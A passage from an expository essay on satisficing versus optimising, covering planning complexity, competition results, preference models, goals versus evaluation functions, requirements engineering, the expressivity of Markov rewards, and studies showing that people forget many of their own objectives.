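A block is in place if it and everything beneath it are already where the goal requires. Every other block must move at least once. A simple procedure is to put all the misplaced blocks on the table, then build the new towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. Moving blocks that are already in place can make the plan much longer. If a tower of 100 blocks needs only its top two swapped, taking the whole tower apart and rebuilding it takes 198 moves instead of 4.

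The shortest plan is harder to find because some blocks can go straight to their final positions and others can't. Suppose A stands on B and C stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Each of the top blocks is in the other's way. The simple procedure takes four moves, but three are enough if A goes on the table, C moves onto B, and A then moves onto D. In a large problem many blocks obstruct one another, and setting one aside may free several others. The shortest plan sets aside as few as possible. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding it is NP-hard, as is keeping as many steps as possible of an old plan. But John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux reported in 1996 that their programs for finding near-optimal plans could handle ten thousand blocks in a second.

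How much a satisficer gains depends on the aspiration level. With 1,000 misplaced blocks, the shortest plan has between 1,000 and 2,000 moves. A planner who will accept 2,000 moves can start at once, but one who will accept only 1,300 may have to solve a problem as hard as finding the shortest plan. A method that could quickly decide whether any given limit was achievable could also quickly find the length of the shortest plan, because about ten such decisions would be enough, as in linear programming.

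### When any plan is hard to find

A planner can always find some plan easily in the blocks world, but this is not true of planning in general. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that, in the standard model of planning, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, a level of difficulty the restless bandit problem also reaches. One source of difficulty is that even the shortest plan may be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has simple rules, but with 64 discs the shortest solution takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves.

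Problems that involve quantities such as fuel or money can be harder still. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) note in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* that planning with unrestricted numbers is undecidable in general, so no program can always determine whether a plan exists. Lowering the aspiration level does not help in these cases, because a planner who accepts any working plan has already set it as low as possible.

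Many practical problems are closer to the blocks world. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), an overview of the fourth International Planning Competition, cites proofs by Malte Helmert that satisficing planning is polynomial in most of the usual test domains, while optimal planning is NP-complete. Polynomial means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Planning researchers use "satisficing" for any planner that doesn't guarantee the quality of its plans. Such a planner may have no aspiration level beyond reaching the goal, and may find an optimal plan without proving it optimal.

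### Results from planning competitions

The competition has had separate tracks for optimal and satisficing planners since 2004. In 2023 both had 30 minutes for each task. An optimal planner earned one point for each task that it solved with a guarantee of minimal cost. A satisficing planner earned the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of its own, so a plan twice as expensive as the reference earned half a point. The best scores in the seven domains, from Fišer and Pommerening (2023), in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, were:

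| Domain | Best optimal planner | Best satisficing planner |
|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | 9 | 9.7 |
| Changing labyrinth | 8 | 14.1 |
| Quantum circuit layout | 14 | 19.7 |
| Recharging robots | 14 | 14.0 |
| Ricochet Robots | 17 | 15.3 |
| Rubik's Cube | 11 | 14.2 |
| Slitherlink | 7 | 6.0 |

The winning optimal planner scored 77 overall and the winning satisficing planner 71.9. These scores don't show which kind of planning was easier, because the scoring rules differed and the two tracks may have had different tasks. The differences between domains are more informative. Taitler and colleagues describe quantum circuit layout, which maps a quantum program onto the hardware that will run it, as relatively easy to solve suboptimally but hard to solve optimally or nearly so. In a third track, which rewarded speed alone, the best planner scored 19.6 in this domain. Each task was worth at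 most one point, so it must have solved at least 20.

Slitherlink is a logic puzzle with a single solution. Its plans differ only in the order of their steps, so every plan is optimal, as Fišer and Pommerening note. A satisficer gains nothing from being willing to accept a longer plan, because none exists. The best scores in the two tracks were close, at 7 and 6.

*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) reports results for both kinds of planner in eight other domains. LAMA, a long-established satisficing planner, solved 558 of 720 problems, or 78 per cent. The best of four existing optimal planners solved 154 of 240, or 64 per cent, and three of the four solved none of the 30 problems in the Barman domain. Moose, a system that learns from training problems, solved almost all the satisficing problems but only 76 per cent of the optimal ones.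 The two sets of problems differed here too, so the percentages measure the gap only roughly.

Satisficing planners have also improved over time. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from past competitions on modern computers with the same 42 domains. The best planner from 2000 solved 537 problems, the best from 2011 solved 781 and the best from 2023 solved 953. But no planner was best in every domain. In one, a planner from 2000 solved all 30 problems, while almost none of the others solved more than 20. Lequen and colleagues left out optimal planners and counted only solved problems, so their results don't show whether the gap between optimal and satisficing planners has narrowed.

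### Assigning a value to each combination

A planning program can measure a plan by counting its moves or adding up their costs. The architect weighing 20 features has no such measure, so needs a rule that assigns a value to each design.

The simplest rule gives each feature a fixed value and adds up the values of those included. This takes 20 numbers. It assumes that a bench is worth the same with or without shade, and a path the same whether or not it leads anywhere. A more flexible rule adds a correction for each pair of features:

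V = Σ vᵢxᵢ + Σ vᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the design includes feature i and 0 if it doesn't, vᵢ is the feature's own value, and vᵢⱼ is the extra gain or loss from having both i and j. The second sum counts each pair once. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so the architect needs 210 numbers. Counting an empty site as 0, the requirements are:

| What the rule allows for | Numbers needed for 20 features |
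|---|---|
| Separate features | 20 |
| Features and pairs | 210 |
| Features, pairs and groups of three | 1,350 |
| Any interaction at all | 1,048,575 |

If the architect could settle one number a minute, the pairwise rule would take three and a half hours to specify, and the unrestricted rule would take about two years of nonstop work.

Hansson and Mayer describe the same problem for a general who judges battle plans by the danger to equipment, the danger to civilians and the proximity of journalists. In their simplified account, the general can value each attribute separately and add up the values if the importance of each attribute does not depend on the others. If there is some dependence, the general needs a more complicated formula. If the importance of every attribute depends on all the others, an analyst can only watch the general's decisions and record the value of one combination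 at a time.

An additive rule can be badly wrong when features interact. Suppose a playground's bare lawn is worth 2. Adding only a sandpit reduces the value to 1, because the sand stays dry and cats use it. Adding only a water pump also reduces it to 1, because the pump makes mud. With both, children can dig channels and build dams, and the site is worth 5. An additive rule would subtract 1 for each feature and predict a value of 0 for the site with both. Correcting that prediction requires adding 5 for the pair, since 2 − 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. The architect can discover this correction only by considering the two features together.

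### Preferences that depend on other features

People can often say which of two things they prefer without saying by how much. Conditional preference networks, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues described in full in 2004, use such statements. For each feature, the network shows which other features affect the preference, and ranks the feature's possible values for each combination of those other features' values, other things being equal.

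Suppose a city always prefers having a climbing frame to not having one. With a frame, it prefers a rubber surface to grass, but without one, it prefers grass. These three preferences rank all four designs. A frame with rubber comes first, then a frame with grass, then grass alone, then rubber alone.

If each of 20 yes-or-no features depends on at most two others, the network needs at most 80 statements, because two features have four combinations. The saving disappears if a feature depends on too many others. A feature that depended on all 19 others would need 524,288 statements by itself.

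A network also makes it easy to find the best design, as long as the dependencies don't run in a circle and every design is available. The architect settles the features one at a time, each after the ones it depends on, and finishes in 20 steps. But a budget may rule out the resulting design. If the city wants both shade and lighting but can afford only one, the network doesn't determine which to choose. Both affordable designs are maximal, like the spending plans that favoured upkeep and play.

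The sandpit and pump break the other condition. The city prefers to include each feature if the other is present and to leave it out otherwise, so the dependencies run in a circle and neither feature can come first. Having both features or neither is better than having just one, but the network can't rank having both above having neither. Each of its statements compares designs that differ in a single feature, and no chain of improvements leads from the lawn with neither, worth 2, to the design with both, worth 5. The architect could treat the pair as one feature with four settings, but would first have to notice that the preferences for the two depend on each other.

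### Dividing a set between two people

When people value combinations differently, they must also tell one another what the combinations are worth. Suppose the two Milwaukee agencies had to divide 20 sites to maximise the total value, and the value of a site to each agency depended on which others it received. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that any procedure that always finds the best division must also reveal enough information to set a price for every possible bundle of sites, of which there are 1,048,575 here.

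This result concerns communication, so faster computers would not help. If one agency values a single bundle unusually highly, a different division could be the best. Suitable prices for all the bundles rule out every alternative at once, but the agencies then need a price for each bundle.

A modest standard requires very little communication. If extra sites never make a bundle worse, each agency can state the value it places on having all 20 sites, and the one that names the higher number can get them all. This always achieves at least half of the best possible total, because neither agency's share of the best division can be worth more than the higher number. Nisan and Segal showed that the communication needed to guarantee more than half grows exponentially with the number of sites. As in the blocks world, getting within a factor of two of the best is easy, but meeting a stricter standard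 may be very hard.

The result allows for any pattern of interactions. If each site's value didn't depend on the others, each agency could list 20 numbers and the better division would be obvious. The result also assumes that each agency already knows what every bundle is worth to it. The Milwaukee administrators couldn't say what another dollar of spending would achieve, so they would have had trouble answering even with time for a million questions.

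### Why step-by-step improvement gets stuck

People often improve a design by changing one part, keeping the change if it helps, and then trying another. Researchers call this hill-climbing. On the bare lawn, adding only the sandpit or only the pump lowers the value from 2 to 1, so a hill-climber rejects each change and never reaches the design worth 5. The lawn is a local maximum because every design one change away is worse.

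Whether a satisficer escapes depends on its aspiration level. With a level of 2, it accepts the lawn. With a level of 3, it rejects the lawn and each design with only one of the two features, so it has to consider changing two features at once. This is a larger search, since a design with 20 features has 20 single changes and 190 double ones. If the satisficer lowers its level to 2 after failing, as Simon's account also allows, it accepts the lawn.

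A higher level doesn't guarantee a better result. If the sandpit and pump together had been worth only 1, the satisficer might have examined all 190 double changes and found nothing. The satisficer can't tell from the single changes which case applies, because they look the same in both.

The trap also depends on how the searcher divides up the problem. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) argues that assessing the difficulty of such a problem requires considering which changes the searcher can make. Someone who thinks of water play as a single item will add the sandpit and pump together and never notice a trap.

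### Satisficing on NK landscapes

The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model in the 1980s to study how interactions between parts affect evolution, and researchers now also use it to study organisations. A design has N parts, each set to yes or no. Each part contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, which depends on its own setting and the settings of K other parts. The design's value is the average of these contributions. Researchers call the values of all the designs a landscape, with better designs at higher points.

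When K is 0, the model is additive, so there is one peak, and a hill-climber can reach it by setting each part separately. When K is N − 1, changing any part redraws every part's contribution, so similar designs have unrelated values. A design is a local maximum if it is better than all N of its neighbours, which has a chance of 1 in N + 1. With 12 parts there are 4,096 designs and about 315 local maxima on average, only one of which is the best design overall.

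Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, compared satisficing with hill-climbing on landscapes of this kind. She simulated organisations in which four managers each made three of 12 yes-or-no decisions. Each manager tried to improve their own decisions over 250 periods, judged new options with some error, and assumed that the other managers would change nothing.

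The satisficing managers examined options one at a time, starting with the smallest changes, and took the first whose expected improvement met their aspiration level. The level was a running average of past improvements. Managers who failed to find a satisfactory option examined more of them in later periods. Wall compared them with hill-climbers who examined either two or six options each period and took the best if it was an improvement. She ran each version 2,500 times and measured performance as a share of the best possible:

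| | Satisficing | Hill-climbing, two options | Hill-climbing, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No interactions between managers** | | | |
| Final performance | 0.993 | 0.951 | 0.996 |
| Runs that found the best design | 60.0% | 15.3% | 66.6% |
| **Medium interactions between managers** | | | |
| Final performance | 0.855 | 0.890 | 0.752 |
| Runs that found the best design | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
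| Periods in which the design changed | 59.8% | 10.9% | 83.5% |

When the managers' decisions didn't affect one another, searching more widely improved performance. The satisficers gradually increased their search to nearly six of their seven alternatives, and did almost as well as the hill-climbers who always examined six. When the decisions interacted, the narrowest search produced the best average result, although the satisficers found the best design more often. As Wall raised the interactions from none to the highest level she tested, final performance fell by about 8.5 percentage points for the narrow hill-climbers, 25 for the satisficers and 34 for the wide hill-climbers.

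Wall's explanation is that the managers kept disrupting one another. A manager would make a change that looked like an improvement, discover a period later that the others had changed something too, and adjust again. Managers who considered more options found more reasons to change. After a run of bad surprises, some satisficers' aspiration levels became negative, so these managers accepted changes they expected to make things worse.

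The wide hill-climbers did worst of all under these conditions, so the poor results can't be due to satisficing alone. Much of the trouble came from four people changing connected parts at the same time, which an architect working alone would avoid. Wall's satisficers also had an aspiration level for improvement, unlike Simon's house seller, who has one for the result itself. A manager in the simulation who had already found the best design would fail to improve on it, and so search more widely. A manager with a fixed standard for the result would have stopped once the design met it, making the situation more stable for the other managers.

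## Why a goal is easier to state than an evaluation function

A manager who wants the best design has to know how each design compares with the rest. Even when a design has few parts, this takes much more information than applying a fixed standard, which only requires knowing which designs pass.

### The information in each

Suppose a playground design has ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 possible designs. A goal might require a fence, a sandpit and step-free access and leave the other seven features open, which accepts 128 designs and rejects 896. A goal of this kind can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible goals. Specifying one of them takes about 16 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

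A strict ranking puts all 1,024 designs in order without ties, and specifying one such ranking takes about 8,770 bits. An architect who worked out a client's ranking by asking the client to compare two designs at a time could need at least that many questions.

This comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a very simple kind of goal against a completely unrestricted ranking. A goal could accept any set of designs, however irregular, and an evaluation function could simply add up one weight for each feature:

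| What someone has to state | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| A goal that demands, forbids or ignores each feature | 16 |
| An additive evaluation function, with whole-number weights from −100 to 100 | 77 |
| A goal that accepts any set of designs | 1,024 |
| A strict ranking of all the designs | 8,770 |

The goal is shorter than the evaluation function in both the simple and the unrestricted case, but an additive evaluation function is far shorter than an unrestricted goal. An additive function is a good choice if each feature's value is independent of the others, which is not true of the sandpit and the pump.

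Bits measure only the length of a statement, and deciding what to state may be harder than writing it down. A client may be certain that the site needs step-free access but have no idea how many benches a tree is worth. The client needs only the first judgement to state the goal, but needs both to set the weights in an evaluation function.

### What a goal leaves out

Suppose an organiser needs 100 chairs for a concert. One supplier has a 0.6 chance of delivering all 100 and will otherwise deliver none. Another is certain to deliver 95. Neither guarantees the goal, so a satisficer in Simon's strict sense rejects both. If the organiser must choose one, the obvious rule is to maximise the chance of meeting the goal. Under that rule, the organiser chooses the first supplier, because the second has no chance of delivering 100.

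Most organisers would prefer the 95 chairs. But if the goal were to complete 100 metres of a bridge by Friday, 95 metres might be no better than none. The two goals have the same form, and neither specifies the value of a partial result.

The organiser can give full success a value of 1 and total failure a value of 0, then ask what chance of full success would be just as good as getting 95 chairs for certain. If the answer is 0.9, the 95 chairs have a value of 0.9 and the second supplier is better. For the bridge, the answer may be 0. This number reflects both how bad the near miss is and how much risk the organiser will accept.

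The computer scientists Peter Haddawy and Steve Hanks explain in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (1998) that the simpler rule, maximising the chance of success, always agrees with maximising expected value only if all successes are equally good and all failures equally bad. The two can disagree if a near miss is worth any more than total failure. Suppose the goal is 100 chairs and 95 are worth a tenth as much. Under the rule, a planner would still choose a 5% chance of 100 chairs, and otherwise none, over a certain 95, although the certain 95 has twice the expected value.

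A goal also doesn't specify what is worth giving up to achieve it, or how to choose between results that satisfy it. If a third supplier could guarantee all 100 chairs for ten times the price, an organiser who considered only the goal would choose that supplier over the one with 95. If two suppliers could guarantee 100, the organiser would have no reason to prefer either, even if one charged twice as much.

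Planning researchers long accepted the limits of specifying only a goal. Haddawy and Hanks examined 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s and found that 55 treated every plan that reached the goal as equally good.

### Goals that hold other things equal

A goal can be treated as a partial description of someone's preferences. The computer scientists Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle used the example of a monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The outcomes in which it gets bananas differ in how long that took, how good the bananas are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many outcomes that meet the goal are therefore worse than many that don't.

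In *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991), Wellman and Doyle proposed that a condition is a goal if, all else being equal, meeting it is at least as good as not meeting it. Under this definition, a monkey can have getting bananas as a goal and still prefer going hungry to breaking a leg.

Goals give only a very incomplete ranking of outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal that the other meets and the two are alike in everything the goals don't cover. Even if all ten playground features are goals, this rule ranks only 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs of designs, or 11 per cent. It doesn't rank a design with a fence but no bench against one with a bench but no fence. To rank them, someone must say how strongly the city wants each feature.

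Whether a condition counts as a goal can also depend on how a person describes the outcomes. In Wellman and Doyle's example, someone prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and prefers not to otherwise. If the description lists the coat and the rain separately, neither wearing the coat nor going without it is a goal. But if the description also lists "wearing a coat while out of the rain" and "wearing no coat while out of the rain" as separate conditions, putting on a coat out of the rain changes those conditions too. Wearing the coat and going without it can then be compared with other things equal only in the rain, where the coat is better. Wearing it therefore becomes a goal, although the person's preferences are the same. It is clearer to state the deeper aim of staying dry, or to make the goal conditional on rain.

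Breaking a goal into parts can also cause trouble, because a planner that treats the sandpit and the pump as separate goals may stop halfway and leave something worse than the bare lawn.

Wellman and Doyle still thought goals useful, because they focus a planner's search and let the planner test locally whether it can stop. They regarded goals as approximations to a complete ranking of outcomes. Someone who cannot compare upkeep with play has no complete ranking to approximate, but can judge that more play is better when upkeep stays the same. The "other things equal" reading therefore also works for incomplete preferences.

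### Credit for partial success

Haddawy and Hanks wanted to rank failures without giving up the practical advantages of goals. A planner can work backwards from a goal by looking for actions that bring it about. If it has only a rule that scores finished plans, it must generate plans and test them, with no indication of how to repair a poor one. Their model therefore keeps each goal separate and measures how fully a plan meets it. In its simplest form, the value of a plan's outcome is

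U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kᵣUᵣ.

Each U runs from 0 to 1 and measures success on one goal, except Uᵣ, which covers resources such as fuel and time. The weights k add up to 1 and set the trade-offs between them.

Suppose a crew must deliver three tons of rock and return the truck clean. An evaluation function gives weights of 0.5 to the rock, 0.3 to the clean truck and 0.2 to saving fuel. One plan delivers all the rock, leaves the truck dirty and scores 0.5 on fuel, for a total of 0.6. Another delivers two tons, which scores 0.6 for the rock, returns the truck clean and scores 0.8 on fuel, for a total of 0.76. If the goal is to do both jobs completely, both plans fail, but the second gets a higher total.

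The model can also assign partial value to a goal met slightly late. *Utility-Directed Planning* describes a similar approach in which a goal keeps its full value until a deadline and then gradually loses value, so a delivery five minutes late is worth more than one the next morning.

The additive form assumes that each goal's contribution doesn't depend on the others. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a truck that must be fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., where doing one without the other is of little use. They would treat the two conditions as parts of a single goal and let them interact. They admit that planners often can't verify independence fully, so in practice someone asks the decision maker about a few cases and then asks some general questions.

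### More goals than a planner can meet

A planner that must meet every goal reports failure if two of them conflict. Benton (2012) observes in *Partial Satisfaction Planning* that the best plan in many real problems meets only some of the goals or misses some deadlines. The usual method gives each goal a value and each action a cost, then looks for the plan with the greatest total value minus total cost.

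Suppose a robot can collect samples worth 10, 8 and 3 from three sites:

| Sites visited | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| First and second | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| All three | 21 | 15 | 6 |

The second site is worth visiting from the first, but not on a separate trip. If the remaining combinations are worse than these, the robot should visit the first two sites and skip the third. A planner told to reach all three would use 15 units. If the robot's battery allowed only 12, that planner would find no plan.

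This method also needs values that the original goals didn't contain, and the value of two goals together may not equal the sum of their separate values. Each photograph in a stereo pair may be worth little without the other. *Method for solving model-based planning with goal utility dependencies*, a patent application, observes that goals' values are not additive in many applications. In those cases the planner needs values for combinations of goals, and the list grows as it did for the architect's features.

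### Goals without a clear test

Requirements engineers, who work out what a software system should do, distinguish hard goals from softgoals. A system clearly meets or fails a hard goal, such as recording every emergency call, but there is no such test for a softgoal. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) gives the example "Ambulances should quickly arrive at incident locations."

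In 1992, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon applied Simon's word "satisficing" to softgoals. Engineers using their approach ask whether there is enough support for the claim that a design serves a softgoal, and little enough against it. This use is looser than Simon's because it involves no aspiration level.

Engineers can turn a softgoal, such as ambulances arriving quickly, into a hard goal by adding a threshold, such as an average arrival time of at most ten minutes. But Jureta points out that this changes the meaning. Under the softgoal, an average of six minutes is better than nine, while under the hard goal both are equally acceptable. The hard goal also means that a system averaging 9.9 minutes passes and one averaging 10.1 fails, a distinction that nobody may have intended.

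Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues (2010) designed the RELAX language for adaptive software that may meet conditions its designers didn't foresee. In one example, an office synchronises Alice's contacts across her devices when she arrives and every 30 minutes afterwards. The original requirement is that all devices use the same data at all times, which a network fault could make impossible. The engineers could specify a response to each kind of fault, but they would have to anticipate them all. The relaxed requirement is that as many devices as possible use the same data, and that all of them eventually do.

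Engineers using RELAX first decide which requirements the system must always meet and leave those unchanged. For each of the others, they identify the uncertain conditions that affect it and what the system can monitor. If those conditions could prevent the system from meeting the requirement, the engineers add a phrase such as "as early as possible" or "as close as possible to". Fuzzy logic gives these phrases a precise meaning by allowing a system to satisfy a requirement to any degree between 0 and 1. An immediate response satisfies "as early as possible" to degree 1, and the degree falls towards 0 as the delay grows.

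Whittle and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase technically allows a response at any later time, because the degree never quite reaches 0. The relaxed requirement specifies which direction is better but not what is good enough, so the fixed requirements have to rule out unacceptable results.

RELAX also leaves open how to trade one relaxed requirement against another. Suppose one configuration synchronises all five devices every 35 minutes, and another synchronises four of them every 30 minutes. A common rule in fuzzy logic scores each configuration by its least satisfied requirement. In this example, five devices rate 0.95, four devices 0.8 and 30 minutes 1. If 35 minutes rates 0.9, the first configuration wins by 0.9 to 0.8, but if it rates 0.7, the second wins by 0.8 to 0.7. The choice depends on how quickly the rating falls as the interval grows past 30 minutes, and the phrase "as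 close as possible to 30 minutes" doesn't specify that.

### Asking people for the missing values

Someone therefore has to supply the trade-offs. *Specification Architectural Viewpoint for Benefit-Cost-Risk-Aware Decision-Making in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) lists questions that the designers of an adaptive system should answer, including how to combine its goals into one benefit, how to combine different kinds of cost, and how to balance benefit against cost.

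*Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) proposes a method for several people to help define an evaluation function, such as a weighted sum. They rank the qualities they care about and negotiate until they agree on priorities. The method draws on the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which derives weights from judgements about how much more important one criterion is than another. Comparing every pair of five criteria takes ten judgements, and some are redundant, which helps to reveal inconsistency. For example, if speed is three times as important as cost, and cost is twice as important as comfort, speed should be six times as important as comfort. The paper is a research preview, and agreement on weights would not show that a weighted sum is the right form.

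People often don't need to state exact weights. To choose between plans A and B by a weighted sum, the official only had to decide whether a point of upkeep was worth more than a point of play. Incremental elicitation therefore collects only information that could improve the choice. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (2012) applies this method to computing systems that manage themselves. It reduces the number of questions most when there are few options, because a new option may raise a question that the earlier answers don't settle.

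### Whether adaptive systems have to compare solutions

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard definition of the requirements problem in 1997. Given a set R of requirements and a set K of facts about the environment, an engineer must find a specification S that is consistent with K and, together with K, implies R. Any specification that meets these conditions is a solution, and the definition includes no way to rank solutions.

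Jureta argues that the standard requirements problem is not enough for adaptive systems. An adaptive system switches to a different configuration when a component fails or its surroundings change, and he holds that it should switch to the best one available. Finding the best configuration requires comparing them, and the standard problem contains no information for doing so. He concludes that the requirements problem for adaptive systems is not a special case of the standard one.

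Jureta's example is a system that must provide two functions, serve a minimum number of users at once and offer a minimum number of products. It can provide each function in five ways, and 20 of the 25 combinations are compatible. When a component fails, the system can switch to configuration S3 or S5 and still meet both minimums. Either configuration solves the standard problem, but the people who commissioned the system prefer the numbers of users and products that S5 supports, so Jureta would have it switch to S5.

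Jureta makes two concessions that weaken the formal conclusion. He accepts that the standard problem covers a system that may switch to any configuration that passes. He also accepts that an engineer could write optimality as a requirement, by demanding that no feasible configuration be preferable to the chosen one. He finds this "rather odd", but it still makes the adaptive problem a special case of the standard one.

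Jureta's point about information is stronger. A requirement to choose the best configuration doesn't supply the ranking needed to find it. When he rewrites the standard problem as an optimisation problem, the requirements don't give him anything to optimise, so he looks for the specification with the fewest components. He then observes that the number of components has nothing to do with the quality people expect from the system.

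Whether a system needs a ranking depends on its situation. If several configurations pass and the minimums cover everything people care about, any of them will do. An earlier article, *The requirements problem for adaptive systems* (Jureta, Borgida and colleagues, 2014), describes adaptation as a series of changes that eventually restore fulfilment of the requirements, which is satisficing. But suppose S3 and S5 fail as well, and the remaining configurations either serve too few users or offer too few products. All of them fail the requirements equally. Unless the system can find another configuration or safely shut down, it has to compare these failures. This situation gives the strongest support for Jureta's view.

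An adaptive system may not be able to find a best option. Jureta considers complete information about preferences "almost certainly infeasible" and expects engineers to obtain a partial ranking at most. Yet his definition of a solution requires a single criterion on which the optimal specification scores highest. A partial ranking doesn't determine such a criterion, though a system can still use it to choose a maximal configuration, meaning one that no other outranks.

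Constantly switching to the best configuration can also waste resources. Jureta allows engineers to relax the problem so that a system keeps its current specification over a wider range of conditions and adapts less often. In practice, this brings his proposal closer to satisficing, since the system tolerates some loss before it looks for a better configuration.

### When a reward expresses less than a goal

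An evaluation function can always reproduce a goal by giving 1 to every result that meets it and 0 to every other. But this may be impossible if the function has to score a course of action one step at a time. Reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, usually scores actions this way. It commonly uses a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but not on earlier events.

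Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. A simplified version of one of their examples involves a robot that passes through two rooms in turn and switches on a red or a blue light in each. Its task is to use a different colour in each room. Let the rewards for red and blue be r₁ and b₁ in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ in the second:

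| Lights | Reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | r₁ + b₂ | Yes |
| Blue, red | b₁ + r₂ | Yes |
| Red, red | r₁ + r₂ | No |
| Blue, blue | b₁ + b₂ | No |

The rewards for the two acceptable courses add up to r₁ + b₁ + r₂ + b₂, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of rewards can make both acceptable courses earn more than the unacceptable ones. The goal fits in one short sentence, but it concerns a relation between two actions that the reward scores separately. An additive rule for the sandpit and pump fails for the same reason.

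Abel and colleagues also describe a task in which an agent must always move in the same direction on a grid, and the state records only its position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

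Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method that produces a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does, but the designer must know the environment to use it. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and still have no single reward that works in both. An adaptive system's reward may therefore stop expressing its task correctly when the environment changes, even if the task stays the same.

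Some of the counterexamples are less serious than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one of them ranks one policy above another although they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The paper also reports that Abel and colleagues later resolved a counterexample by adding information to the state. On the grid, the state could record the agent's first direction as well as its position. A reward of 1 for each move in that direction, and 0 for any other, would then express the task.

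Reward machines provide this kind of memory. They move between a finite set of internal states as events happen, and the reward depends on both the machine's state and the environment's. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) explains that such a reward can depend on history while remaining Markov in the two states combined. But *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines are less expressive than linear temporal logic, a formal language for goals that unfold over time, because they cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence. One such condition is that a robot must keep returning to its charging station for ever.

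A Markov reward may also be unable to express other tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which such a reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

Adding memory is practical only if the designer knows what the system should remember. After ten moves in four possible directions, an agent on a large grid has more than a million possible histories. A memory with five settings, one for each direction and one for "not yet moved", is enough for this task, but the designer can choose it only because the goal is already clear.

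## Why standards of goodness are hard to list in advance

Before a designer chooses what a robot should remember, or an official sets the minimum standards a playground must meet, they have to decide what matters in the result. Few people can list everything that matters to them on request. They forget some criteria and recognise others only when an example violates them. Some criteria matter only in certain contexts. Others form through experience, so nobody could have listed them at the start.

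### Forgotten objectives

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how many relevant objectives people forget to list. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision, and then to tick all that applied on a master list of about 30 possible objectives. The students then matched the ticked items to the entries on their own lists. A ticked item with no match was an objective that the student considered relevant but had left out.

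The first two groups had already chosen a business school and listed their objectives for that choice. The third group was still looking for summer internships. These students had a week to think, received a reminder partway through, and could consult other people.

| | Business school | Executive programme | Summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
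| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Left out | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

All three groups left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later ticked, including many important ones. In the first group, 71 per cent left out at least one of their five most important objectives, and 10 per cent left out the most important one. The figures were 79 and 35 per cent in the second group, who ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The third group rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had left out.

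Laziness probably doesn't explain the omissions. If students had stopped writing too soon, those who listed the fewest objectives should have ticked the most extra items, but in the first group the two numbers were slightly positively correlated. The true rate of omission may also be higher than measured, because the students matched items generously. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts.

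The master list may also have given the students objectives they didn't already have, which is harder to rule out. Bond and colleagues added a decoy objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship group's rating form, and the students rated it only 2.9, which shows that they read the form carefully. But they had already ticked the other items as relevant, so their higher ratings for those don't show that they cared about them before seeing the list. A student who ticks "helps me develop my leadership skills" may have forgotten that objective or may have just adopted it.

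Experienced managers also omit objectives when asked to list them. In 1995, Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, which Seagate Technology had formed from about a dozen companies. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and society, and the executives could amend their lists afterwards. The combined list contained 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 (36 per cent), and only one had named more than half. When Keeney presented the combined list, the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because they approved the list as a group without going through it item by item.

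Bond and colleagues did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions. Leaving out an objective does not affect a choice if every option does equally well on it, and the experiments did not measure how often that happened.

### What prompting recovers

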